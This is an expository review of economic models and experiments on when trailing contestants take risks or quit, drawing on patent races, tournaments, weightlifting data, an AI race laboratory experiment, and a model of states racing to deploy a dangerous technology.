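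In general, a stake of *e* buys a chance of e/d, which is worth the money only if the gap is smaller than the prize. A laggard in a one-shot contest without gambling gives up at the same point, so a fair bet that the laggard pays for in full doesn't make it persist from further behind. To do that, the gamble has to offer more than the laggard puts in, perhaps because trying an untested idea requires only a small stake or because somebody else would bear part of the loss.

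### A private disaster and a loss if the rival wins

Gambles in research, war and business can end in something worse than failure. Suppose the gamble carries a chance *q* of a disaster in which the laggard loses *D*, whether or not the laggard wins the contest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants faced a private risk of roughly this kind. Suppose the laggard also loses *L* if its rival wins, as a country might if an enemy got a new weapon first.

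Quitting hands the rival a certain victory and so costs *L*. Measured from that starting point, with *P*ₛ as the chance of winning by the ordinary method and *P*_S as the chance by gambling, the three choices are worth

$$\text{quit: } 0, \qquad \text{ordinary method: } P_s(V+L) - c, \qquad \text{gamble: } P_S(V+L) - c - qD$$

The laggard picks the largest. It gambles when two conditions hold:

$$P_S(V+L) > c + qD \qquad \text{and} \qquad (P_S - P_s)(V+L) > qD$$

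so the gamble has to cover the cost of staying plus the expected disaster, and the extra chance it brings has to be worth the disaster by itself. If the gamble fails either test, the laggard uses the ordinary method as long as *P*ₛ(V + L) covers *c*, and otherwise quits. The loss from a rival's victory has the same effect as a bigger prize, because winning is the only way to avoid it.

In the next table, the prize is still 100, the cost is 10 and the spreads are 1 and 2. The second column is *L*, and the last two columns give the largest gap at which the laggard still makes each choice.

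| Expected cost of disaster, *qD* | Loss if the rival wins | Uses the ordinary method up to | Gambles up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 2.56 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.26 | 2.07 |
| 15 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.28 | never |
| 5 | 100 | 0.13 | 2.88 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.55 | 2.07 |

If gambling carries no risk of disaster, the laggard gambles however small the lead is. If the risk is small, the laggard works carefully when the gap is small, gambles when it is moderate and quits when it is large. As the risk grows, the range of gaps at which it gambles shrinks from both ends. If the rival's victory does the laggard no harm, this range disappears once the expected loss from disaster exceeds about 16. The range reappears when the laggard fears the rival's victory. For example, when the expected loss from disaster is 20, a laggard that would otherwise quit at a gap of 1.28 will gamble at gaps as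 large as 2.07 if it would lose 100 from defeat.

A laggard that is nearly ruined may also ignore most of the danger. Suppose the gamble has a 10% chance of causing 200 in damage, but the firm has only 20 left to lose. Its own expected loss is 2 instead of 20, so it will gamble at gaps of up to 2.35, where a solvent firm would never gamble.

All this assumes that a laggard can escape the disaster by quitting. If the disaster would harm both sides, a laggard must also consider what its rival will do next. The forum post *Pause from Behind Losing Heroically* argues that a laggard with no hope of winning might prefer to stop because that would be a safer way to lose.

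### Models in which contestants choose only the risk

Most economic models of gambling by laggards leave out some part of this calculation, and the simplest leave out effort. *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral 2003) considers an endless race in which each player chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance way of moving forward. Under certain conditions, the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one, which formalizes the sporting idea that a side that is behind has nothing to lose. These conditions are sufficient for the pattern, but not every race meets them.

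Cabral and Anderson (2004; journal version 2007) reach a similar result in continuous time in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*. Their players control how variable the gap between them is, but not which way it tends to move. Each earns a continuing income that rises with its lead, within upper and lower limits. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Effort doesn't reduce the players' payoffs and they can't leave, so the model doesn't address quitting.

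The limits on income explain much of this. A firm near the bottom loses almost nothing by falling further behind, and one near the top gains almost nothing by pulling further ahead. A laggard in between may have plenty to lose. Suppose a firm earns 40 a year when level with its rival, 30 when one step behind and nothing when two or more steps behind. A gamble moves it one step forward or one step back with equal probability. From two steps behind, the firm could gain 30 and has nothing to lose, so it gambles. From one step behind, it could gain 10 or lose 30, so it plays safe if it thinks only about next year. A more patient firm might still gamble from there if a long period of dominance would bring in far more than 40 a year.

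A trailing player may also take no more risk than the leader. Cabral and Anderson give a condition under which both players choose the risky option whenever neither is too far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant. In such a race, risk-taking by the player slightly behind is weak evidence of desperation, because the leader is taking the same risk.

*A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 2009) models a contest with an end date, in which two players control only the variance of a moving score and care only about who is ahead when time runs out. Unlike the market position of Cabral and Anderson's firms, the score earns the players nothing before then, so a laggard has less reason to protect a respectable second place.

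*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends the greatest variability for a contestant with a low average, a large handicap or a poor earlier result, and the least for one in a strong position. But in some of the contests it covers, an intermediate level is best even for a contestant in a weak position.

A laggard can also gamble by doing something different from the leader, even if the new approach is no more variable in itself. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, players divide a fixed amount of resources between research paths, so again they do not choose how much effort to make. If both follow the same path, they make the same discoveries and hit the same dead ends, and the gap between them hardly changes. The laggard therefore prefers another path, even a less promising one.

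Taking a separate path from the leader can greatly improve the laggard's chance of winning. Suppose each side's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the laggard is 1 behind. If both take the same path and their luck has a correlation of 0.9, the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of only √(2 × 0.1), or 0.45, and the laggard wins 1.3% of the time. If the laggard takes a separate path and their luck is uncorrelated, the standard deviation rises to √2, or 1.41. The laggard then wins 18% of the time, even if the separate path sets it back by another 0.3 on average.

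The same choice widens the gap on average, from 1 to 1.3, which Cabral calls increasing dominance. An observer who saw trailing contestants fall further behind might conclude that they were discouraged, even though each had made the choice that gave them the best chance of winning.

### Models in which contestants choose effort as well

Risk also changes how hard the two sides work, and this can matter more to them than who wins. The standard setting is the rank-order tournament of Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, in which output is effort plus luck and the higher output wins a fixed prize, such as a promotion. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) lets contestants choose both the average and the spread of their output. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and exert little effort.

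Equal rivals gamble in Hvide's tournament although neither is trying to catch up. Each has an even chance of winning however widely their outputs vary, but taking more risk makes the result depend less on effort, so both can work less. Doubling the combined spread of their outputs halves the return to effort when the contestants are level. Hvide finds that an employer could stop this by giving the top prize for the most moderate output.

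In *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments with Overconfident Players* (2025), two overconfident rivals each believe they are the favorite and that a greater role for luck would hurt them, so they may take less risk than rational players would. By the same logic, a trailing contestant who doesn't know they are behind may not gamble when doing so would help.

Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, extend the idea to unequal rivals. Each side first chooses a safe or a risky method. Both see these choices and then decide how hard to work. Neither can leave, though either may choose to make no effort, which is free. Ability adds directly to output, so the gap *d* can also stand for a head start. If the two sides' combined spread is σ, the prize is *w* and effort *e* costs ke²/2, both make the same effort:

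$$e = \frac{w}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the return to effort from the simple model, multiplied by w/k, and it peaks where σ equals *d*.

A gamble by the laggard improves the laggard's chance of winning, which Kräkel and Sliwka call the likelihood effect. It also changes how much effort both sides make. When the rivals are close, more risk leads both to exert less effort. When the gap is large, more risk makes the outcome less certain, so both exert more.

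Kräkel and Sliwka conclude that a laggard may choose low risk when the gap is large and the prize is high relative to the cost of effort. When the gap is small and the prize is high, both contestants may gamble. At some gaps in between, each prefers to match the other's choice, so either both gamble or neither does. When the prize is low relative to the cost of effort, the usual pattern holds, in which the leader plays safe and the laggard gambles.

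A numerical example shows a weakness in the finding about cautious laggards. Suppose the prize is 100, the gap is 2 and the cost of effort is 2e². The combined spread is 1 if both sides play safe and 2 if the laggard gambles. By the formula, each side's effort is 1.35 in the safe case and 3.02 in the risky one. The laggard expects to lose 1.4 by playing safe and 2.4 by gambling, so it prefers safety, as Kräkel and Sliwka predict. But an effort of 1.35 is not an equilibrium choice, because the laggard could avoid any loss by making no effort, and could expect to gain about 28 by working hard enough to draw level with the leader.

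With normally distributed luck and this kind of cost, the same problem arises whenever the formula makes low risk the better choice for the laggard. When the cost of effort is higher, the formula holds and the laggard gambles. At a cost of 12.5e², for instance, gambling is worth 12.9 to the laggard and playing safe only 1.7. A laggard could still have reason to avoid provoking a relaxed leader into trying harder, but showing this would require a different distribution of luck, a different cost of effort or a more careful treatment of equilibrium.

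*Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition* (Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, 2008) avoids this difficulty by allowing only two levels of effort. Low effort has no cost, and high effort costs the underdog more than the favorite. Only one contestant, the challenger, chooses the level of risk. Neither has a head start, so each has an even chance of winning if both make the same effort.

Suppose the prize is 100, and a side that works hard against an idle rival wins 80% of the time at low risk and 60% at high risk. The table gives each side's expected payoff at low risk and then at high risk, for three pairs of costs.

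| Cost of high effort: favorite, underdog | Who works hard: low risk, high risk | Favorite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 40 | favorite, favorite | 75, 55 | 20, 40 |
| 15, 25 | both, neither | 35, 50 | 25, 50 |
| 5, 25 | both, favorite | 45, 55 | 25, 40 |

The underdog gains from high risk in every row. Where the underdog's high effort costs 40, it never works hard and only wants more luck, while the favorite wants less. When the costs are 15 and 25, high risk leads both sides to stop working, and both are better off.

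With costs of 5 and 25, the favorite gambles to discourage the underdog. At low risk, the underdog would work hard and win half the time. At high risk, hard work improves its chances too little to justify the cost, so it stops trying and its chance of winning falls to 40%. Risk can thus cause the discouragement effect as well as counteract it. When the prize is very low or very high, the amount of risk makes no difference in this model, because neither side works hard for a very low prize and both do for a very high one.

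Patent-race models also combine the two choices. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which has two stages of innovation, the leader invests more and the follower is more likely to take the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average. In *Two Ways to the Top*, two firms climb a ladder of product quality and choose at each step between a standard technology and a "crazy" one. The follower switches to the crazy technology once the gap is large, because catching up by ordinary research gets more expensive as the gap grows and the cost of a long shot does not. A large lead can therefore discourage ordinary research while encouraging the follower to gamble.

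### A race in which laggards gamble and then quit

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) combines a cost of effort, a choice of risk and the freedom to quit in a single race. The title refers to the long, desperate throw that a losing American football team makes at the end of a game. Each of the two contestants pays a running cost *c* while it stays in the race, and can't return once it leaves. It can advance at a steady rate or make a risky move that may take it forwards or backwards.

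Whoever is ahead has a constant chance λ per year of a breakthrough, which ends the race and wins the whole prize, *P*. The trailing side can't win until it takes the lead. This makes trailing a greater disadvantage than in most patent races, where a laggard might make the discovery first.

A laggard that stays in always gambles, however poor the risky move is on average. If it advanced steadily, the leader could do the same and the gap would never close, so the laggard would be bearing its running costs for nothing. The laggard quits once the gap exceeds a certain size, *k*.

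If the risky move is neither better nor worse on average than the safe one, Liu's equations give the cutoff as

$$k = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(r+\lambda)}}\;\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(\frac{R+\sqrt{R^2+8}}{4}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\lambda P}{c}$$

Here σ is the spread of the risky move over a year, and *r* is the interest rate. *R* compares what the leader can expect to win each year with what it spends. The function arcosh is zero at 1, so the cutoff is zero when *R* is 1 and the leader only breaks even. Above 1, arcosh rises, eventually about as slowly as a logarithm.

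To see how far a trailing contestant will fall behind before quitting, suppose the running cost is 10 a year, the chance of a breakthrough is 20% a year, the interest rate is 5% and the spread is 1.

| Prize | Gap at which the laggard quits |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 |

Once the prize is large, each tenfold increase in the prize adds about 3.3 to the cutoff, and a tenfold cut in the running cost has the same effect. As the cost goes to zero, the cutoff grows without limit, so a laggard who can stay for free never quits, just as in the simple model.

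The cutoff is also proportional to the spread. If the risky move becomes almost as predictable as the safe one, even the slightest lead makes the laggard drop out, as in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues. The same happens if the risky move is very bad on average. In Liu's model the laggard stays only because it can gamble, whereas in Harris and Vickers's race with uncertainty it can make progress by ordinary effort.

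Faster breakthroughs make the lead more valuable but leave less time to catch up. With a prize of 100, raising the breakthrough rate from 0.2 to about 0.8 a year increases the cutoff from 1.2 to 1.6, but at a rate of 5 a year the cutoff is back to 1.2. A laggard may therefore give up sooner when it thinks the finish is very close, even though the prize has not changed.

The leader's behavior depends on how good the risky move is. If it is no better on average than the safe one, the leader plays safe. If it is much better, both sides use it all the time. If it is only moderately better, the leader plays safe while the race is close but gambles when the laggard is about to quit, because success would end the race and failure would still leave a comfortable lead. The laggard also gambles at that point, to get back into the race.

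Liu's model has no disaster, so even a contestant who is only slightly behind gambles. Adding a private risk, as in the simple model, would give such a contestant a reason to be careful. Liu also proves that the equilibrium is unique within a broad class of well-behaved equilibria, but leaves open whether others exist outside that class.

In an extended version of the race, the side behind can also make the breakthrough, though at a lower rate, and the loser gets a smaller prize. Suppose that each year the laggard has a 5% chance of winning 100, the leader has a 20% chance of finishing first, and staying in the race costs the laggard 10. Without a second prize, the laggard expects to win only 5 a year. A second prize of 25, which it forfeits if it quits, adds another 5. The laggard then covers its costs and won't quit, however large the lead.

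Liu finds that a sponsor with a large enough budget can best keep both sides competing by making the first prize only slightly larger than the second. If the budget is too small to keep a trailing contestant in indefinitely, giving it all to the winner makes the trailing contestant tolerate the largest deficit before quitting.

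## Do people who trail take more risks? Sports, tournaments and a 2026 AI race experiment

In theory, a contestant who is moderately behind gambles, and one who is much further behind quits if staying in takes effort or money. This is hard to test in real contests because a bad result may come from a failed gamble or from ordinary bad luck. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, cite evidence that mutual funds with poor returns by midyear became more volatile, and that losing soccer teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. Their own study uses weightlifting, where competitors announce in advance the weight they will attempt.

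### Weightlifters behind the leader

A lifter gets three attempts at the snatch, which raises the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which raises it in two. Before each attempt the lifter announces a weight. Only the heaviest successful lift of each type counts, and the sum of the two decides the ranking. Within each type, the weight can't go down from one attempt to the next, and after a success it must go up by at least 1 kg.

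Genakos and Pagliero treat announcing a heavier weight as a riskier choice, because it adds more to the score if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. Lifters succeed with 73% of their first snatches but only 32% of their last clean and jerk attempts, so the ranking changes a lot during a competition.

The data cover 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. The most careful comparisons are between attempts by the same lifter in the same competition, made when the lifter held different ranks. They also control for the previous weight and whether that lift succeeded, because a lifter who opened cautiously might rank low and then add a lot of weight without taking much risk.

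| Place before the attempt | Extra weight announced, compared with being first |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |
| Below 17th | no significant difference |

Lifters just behind the leader took more risk than the leader, and those furthest behind took less risk than those just behind. These figures may understate the peak in risk-taking, because earlier good or bad luck affects both a lifter's place and the next announcement. When Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this, lifters in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than leaders, which is about half the usual increase between attempts. The difference from leaders disappeared somewhere between 11th and 15th place. An extra 1.8 kg is still a modest gamble, because it lowers the chance of success by about two percentage points.

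The largest differences between neighboring places were between first and second and between third and fourth. A leader can't gain a place by taking a risk, while a lifter in fourth place can gain a medal. Lifters also responded to their distance from rivals, announcing 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival above was close and the one below was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the rival above was far away and the one below was close.

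Risk-taking may fall towards the bottom of the ranking because lifters there can still gain places with an ordinary lift, rather than because they have given up. A lifter in 20th place has almost no chance of a medal, but a successful lift would raise that lifter by 3.7 places on average, compared with 1.6 for someone in 10th. In a contest with a single prize, a contestant that far behind would not have this reason to play safe.

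The results also don't suggest that trailing lifters had stopped trying. At any given weight, a lifter was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first, and the chance was higher still at lower ranks. Genakos and Pagliero think the most likely explanation is pressure at the top. However, they left out lifters who skipped an attempt. Only about 1% of attempts were skipped, and many of those lifters had probably secured their place already, but some may have given up.

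### Safe and risky choices in the laboratory

*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) studied two contestants who choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. In the model, their choices depend on the size of the lead and on how closely their luck is correlated if both take the risk. Participants in a laboratory experiment mostly behaved as the model predicted.

Whether the leader should copy a laggard's gamble depends on how correlated their luck is. Suppose the leader is 1 ahead, and the risky strategy adds luck with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only the laggard gambles, it wins 16% of the time. If both gamble and their luck is independent, the laggard wins 24% of the time, so the leader should play safe. If their luck is closely correlated, the laggard can hardly ever catch up when both gamble, as in Cabral's model of research paths.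 The leader then wants to copy the laggard, and the laggard wants to do whatever the leader doesn't, so each has to be unpredictable. The laggard plays safe about half the time.

The size of the lead matters if the risky strategy is also better on average. If that strategy adds 0.5 on average and the two sides' luck is independent, the leader should gamble too when its lead is below about 1.7 and play safe when it is larger. A leader who takes risks may therefore be playing correctly, and a laggard who plays safe may still be trying to win.

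Lee and Wang (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback*, tested a related model in which two players learn the score partway through. The model predicts that both leaders and laggards will sometimes take a long shot. Players' choices matched its predictions 78% of the time. When the model predicted the safe tactic, 95% of players chose that tactic, which suggests that they were worse at recognising when a long shot was worthwhile. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts choices and the second counts players.

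People may also work harder and gamble more at the same time. In *GRIND OR GAMBLE?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2020) let participants invest in raising their average performance, in widening its spread, or in both. Participants invested more in spread when the winner took the whole prize than under other schemes, as theory predicts. A scheme with three prize levels could control both kinds of investment, but imperfectly, partly because participants tended to stick with their earlier choices. Because the experiment compared prize schemes, it is better evidence about what makes contestants gamble in general than about how they respond to falling behind.

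### A race between Safe and Unsafe development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes a longer race in which participants recruited online played in pairs as companies seeking "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, and they could see each other's past choices and progress. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development one and a half.

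The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round than Safe, whatever the opponent did.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

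Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so players who trailed had a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. A player who is certain to lose earns 1.4 more each round by choosing Unsafe and runs no risk. A player who is certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% also earns 1.4 more from each Unsafe choice, but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a setback and so loses more than 10 units on average.

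In the 90% group, a player could earn more by losing than by winning. Against an opponent who always chose Unsafe, a player who did the same would tie and earn 6.8 units on average. A player who chose Safe once and Unsafe from then on would finish half a step behind and earn 16.6 with no risk, while the winner could expect about 12. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that deliberately staying behind is safer when the risk is this high.

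### Two failed predictions

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. They measured that attitude by having each participant pick one of six gambles before the race.

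Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behavior in the race.

The researchers then added the group with a 10% maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more than in either of the other groups in a direct comparison, but not once the analysis controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The new group also played months later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum and 43% in the group with a 90% maximum.

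### Race position and the opponent's last choice

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance. It covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round on, and estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe varied with the player's lead and with each player's choice in the previous round.

In one full version of the analysis, which controlled for the player's first-round choice, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. The coefficient was −0.296 (p = 0.048), so each step of lead multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74. Without that control, the coefficient was −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

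Both figures apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the effect of position changed by 0.466 in the opposite direction (p = 0.011). Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of one more step of lead in each situation. A minus sign means players further ahead chose Unsafe less.

| Previous round | Allowing for the first-round choice | Not allowing for it |
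|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.25 |

After choosing Unsafe, players who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again than players who were ahead. This applies to more than half of the choices, since players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. A simpler analysis that estimates a single effect of position for all situations also gives a small positive figure, which is not significant at the 5% level. The paper's title is therefore much too strong for the evidence.

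The simpler analysis might miss a real tendency for leaders to ease off. Players can get ahead in this game only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents, so those in front tend to be the ones who favor Unsafe anyway. This would also explain why the result is stronger after allowing for the first-round choice, which partly captures how much a player favors Unsafe. The data can't settle whether leaders do ease off, because the experiment didn't assign leads at random.

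The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. In the same full version, its coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The coefficient fell to 0.282, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. Part of the link may therefore come from pairs in which both players happened to like Unsafe. The main analysis also leaves most of the variation in choices unexplained.

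Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a model in which strategies spread by imitation. Each player always chooses Safe, always chooses Unsafe, or opens with one of the two and then copies the opponent's last choice. The model roughly reproduces the differences between the three groups. But none of its strategies depends on who is ahead, so the fit is not evidence about whether players take more risks when they fall behind.

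### An experiment that includes quitting

The AI race could not show a discouragement effect, because participants could not leave and neither option cost anything, so they would have saved nothing by trying less. Gaps stayed small because a lead could grow by at most half a step per round. After five rounds the largest possible gap was two and a half steps, and only if one player had always chosen Unsafe and the other always Safe. Kassab and Xie's patent-race experiment, in which players couldn't gamble, tested whether laggards stop investing, while the AI race tests whether they gamble when they have to keep playing.

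The gamble was also unusual in that Unsafe guaranteed an extra half step. It therefore made a player's earnings more variable but not their progress, and it could close a gap only in rounds when the leader chose Safe. A setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an accident with a dangerous technology might harm everyone.

A better test would assign the gap at random and let participants quit, work carefully or gamble. In the simplest version, each participant would play against a leader whose position is fixed, which separates the response to the gap from the response to an opponent's behavior. The numbers could come from the simple model of gambling with a private disaster, in which the prize is 100, staying in costs 10, and luck has a spread of 1 with the careful method and 2 with the risky one. The risky method also carries a 10% chance of losing 50, whether or not the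 participant wins.

Running the experiment in three versions would show what each option changes. The table gives the choice with the highest expected payoff in each.

| Gap | Can quit or gamble | Can quit but not gamble | Can gamble but not quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | work carefully | work carefully | work carefully |
| 1 | gamble | work carefully | gamble |
| 1.75 | gamble | quit | gamble |
| 3 | quit | quit | gamble |

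At a gap of 3, trailing players would leave if they could, so the version with no exit makes them look reckless. At a gap of 1.75, they would keep competing if they could gamble, but they look discouraged in the version that doesn't let them. Each of the existing experiments could mislead in one of these ways.

Real participants would switch less sharply than the table suggests, since people who trailed in earlier experiments gave up gradually and often later than theory predicts. Comparing the versions would still be informative. If people at a gap of 1.75 quit much less often once they can gamble, the option to gamble is keeping them in the contest. If most people at a gap of 3 gamble even when they can leave, discouragement is weaker than the theory implies.

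Later versions of the experiment could let participants buy extra progress, as Andersson and colleagues did, which would show whether laggards cut their effort before they quit. They could also replace the fixed leader with a person, who might ease off or copy the laggard's gamble.

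## Two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology

A state that deploys a dangerous technology too early can harm its rival as well as itself. In 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, and some of that worry lasted until the first test in 1945. The United States built the bomb anyway, partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one.

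*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2022), analyses when a state in such a race will deploy a technology before it has learned how to do so safely. Whether a state that is behind will do this depends mostly on how much it fears defeat and how well its inferior technology works.

### The rules of the race

Two states race to deploy a new technology. The first to deploy it successfully gains a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. In every round, a state below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up a level, whatever it does.

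Each state then either waits or deploys. A state at level 2 can deploy its most powerful version of the technology or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version, which it understands poorly. President Eisenhower faced a choice similar to that of a state at level 2 when he let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion on their own authority. This made a fast response more likely, but it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

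An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that ends it, or fail harmlessly and let the race continue. The chance of disaster is δ₀ if a state deploys the most powerful version it can, and a smaller δ₁ if it deploys a version one level below its knowledge. The chance of a harmless failure is σ₁ for a level 1 version and a lower σ₂ for a level 2 version. If both states deploy in the same round, the more powerful version is tried first, and if the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides the order. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can't fail or cause a disaster.

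Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call 1 − σ₁ "low-tech performance". The name is slightly misleading, because 1 − σ₁ is the chance that a level 1 version either wins or causes a disaster. The laggard's chance of winning with one attempt is only 1 − σ₁ − δ₀.

The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get −1. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how bad it is for a state if its rival wins, relative to the disaster. Britain would probably not mind much if the United States were first to build a new weapon, so its *e* would be low, while Russia's would be higher. The model assumes that *e* is always below 1, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

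### When the laggard gambles

A simplified version with a single decision shows what tempts the laggard. Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and the leader will certainly win unless the laggard deploys now. If the laggard waits, it gets −e. If it deploys, it gets −1 with probability δ₀ and −e with probability σ₁, and otherwise it wins and gets 0. Deploying is better when −δ₀ − eσ₁ is greater than −e, which means

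$$e\,(1-\sigma_1) > \delta_0$$

Let δ₀ be 0.11 and low-tech performance be 0.25, so an attempt has a 14% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.6, the left side is 0.15 and the laggard deploys. If enmity is 0.3, the left side is 0.075 and the laggard waits.

Compared with defeat, a win is better for the laggard by *e* and a disaster is worse by 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0.6, a disaster is worse than defeat by 0.4, and the laggard's expected loss from a disaster is smaller than its expected gain from a win. If enmity were close to 1, the laggard would hardly care whether it met defeat or disaster, and would deploy even if a disaster were much more likely than a win.

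The next table keeps the chance of disaster at 11% and changes how well the laggard's technology works.

| Low-tech performance, 1 − σ₁ | Laggard's chance of winning | Deploys if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1% | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | 4% | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 39% | 0.22 |

The incapable laggard at the top of the table waits unless it regards defeat as almost as bad as the disaster. The capable laggard further down gambles at much lower levels of enmity. Both enmity and capability are necessary, because a friendly laggard has no reason to run the risk and a hostile one with useless technology can't gain from it.

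Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader don't need to cheat, so the runners most likely to take an illegal shortcut are somewhere in between. The comparison is a little loose, because in the basic model the laggard has a real decision to make only when the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The laggard is "far behind" when level 1 technology works badly, not when it has more levels to climb.

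In the full race, the laggard is not certain to lose, because it may catch up and the leader's attempts may fail. If *L* is the loss the laggard expects from waiting, it deploys when *L*(1 − σ₁) is greater than δ₀. Suppose enmity is 0.6 but the laggard would have an even chance of winning if it waited. Its expected loss is then 0.3 instead of 0.6, and it waits if its low-tech performance is 0.25. A laggard with a realistic chance of catching up is therefore more careful than an equally hostile laggard with no such chance.

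### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

The main result about gaps, Proposition 2, compares the chance that the race ends in disaster when the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1 (a gap) with the chance when both are at level 2 (a tie). It requires δ₁ to be low enough, δ₀ to be in a middle range, and knowledge to advance either slowly enough or quickly enough. There is then a threshold τ, somewhere above 2δ₁, such that:

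- if e(1 − σ₁) is above τ, the laggard deploys and a gap is more dangerous than a tie;
- if e(1 − σ₁) is above 2δ₁ but no higher than τ, the laggard waits and a tie is more dangerous than a gap;
- if e(1 − σ₁) is 2δ₁ or less, nobody deploys before reaching level 3, and there is no risk of disaster in either position.

The limit of 2δ₁ comes from the case where the states are tied. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of getting there first and so expects to lose e/2. By the rule above, a tied state will deploy its weaker, safer version if (e/2)(1 − σ₁) is greater than δ₁, which is the same as e(1 − σ₁) being greater than 2δ₁.

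The threshold τ has the same role as δ₀ in the single-decision version, adjusted for what may happen later in the race. The risk δ₀ must be low enough that a hostile laggard accepts it but high enough that tied rivals do not. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The paper's calculations suggest that a tie is also at least as safe as a gap for many other values, if enmity and low-tech performance are high.

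In the paper's illustration, δ₀ is 0.11, δ₁ is 0.01 and σ₂ is 0.75. The model's assumptions then keep low-tech performance below 0.15, so the laggard's chance of winning with one attempt is always less than 4%. At the highest levels of enmity, the laggard deploys anyway, although it is almost three times as likely to cause a disaster as to win.

An example shows how large these effects can be. The two disaster risks stay the same, low-tech performance is again 0.25, and σ₂ is 0.6. Each state has a 1% chance of moving up a level each round. One attempt then has these possible results.

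| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, its only version | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| Leader, weaker version | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| Leader, strongest version | 29% | 11% | 60% |

Solving the whole race with these numbers gives the following equilibrium behavior and chances that the race ends in disaster.

| Enmity | Laggard | Leader | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk with a tie |
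|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | waits | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | waits | deploys weaker version | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.6 | deploys | deploys weaker version | 23% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | deploys | deploys strongest version | 32% | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | deploys | deploys strongest version | 32% | 27% |

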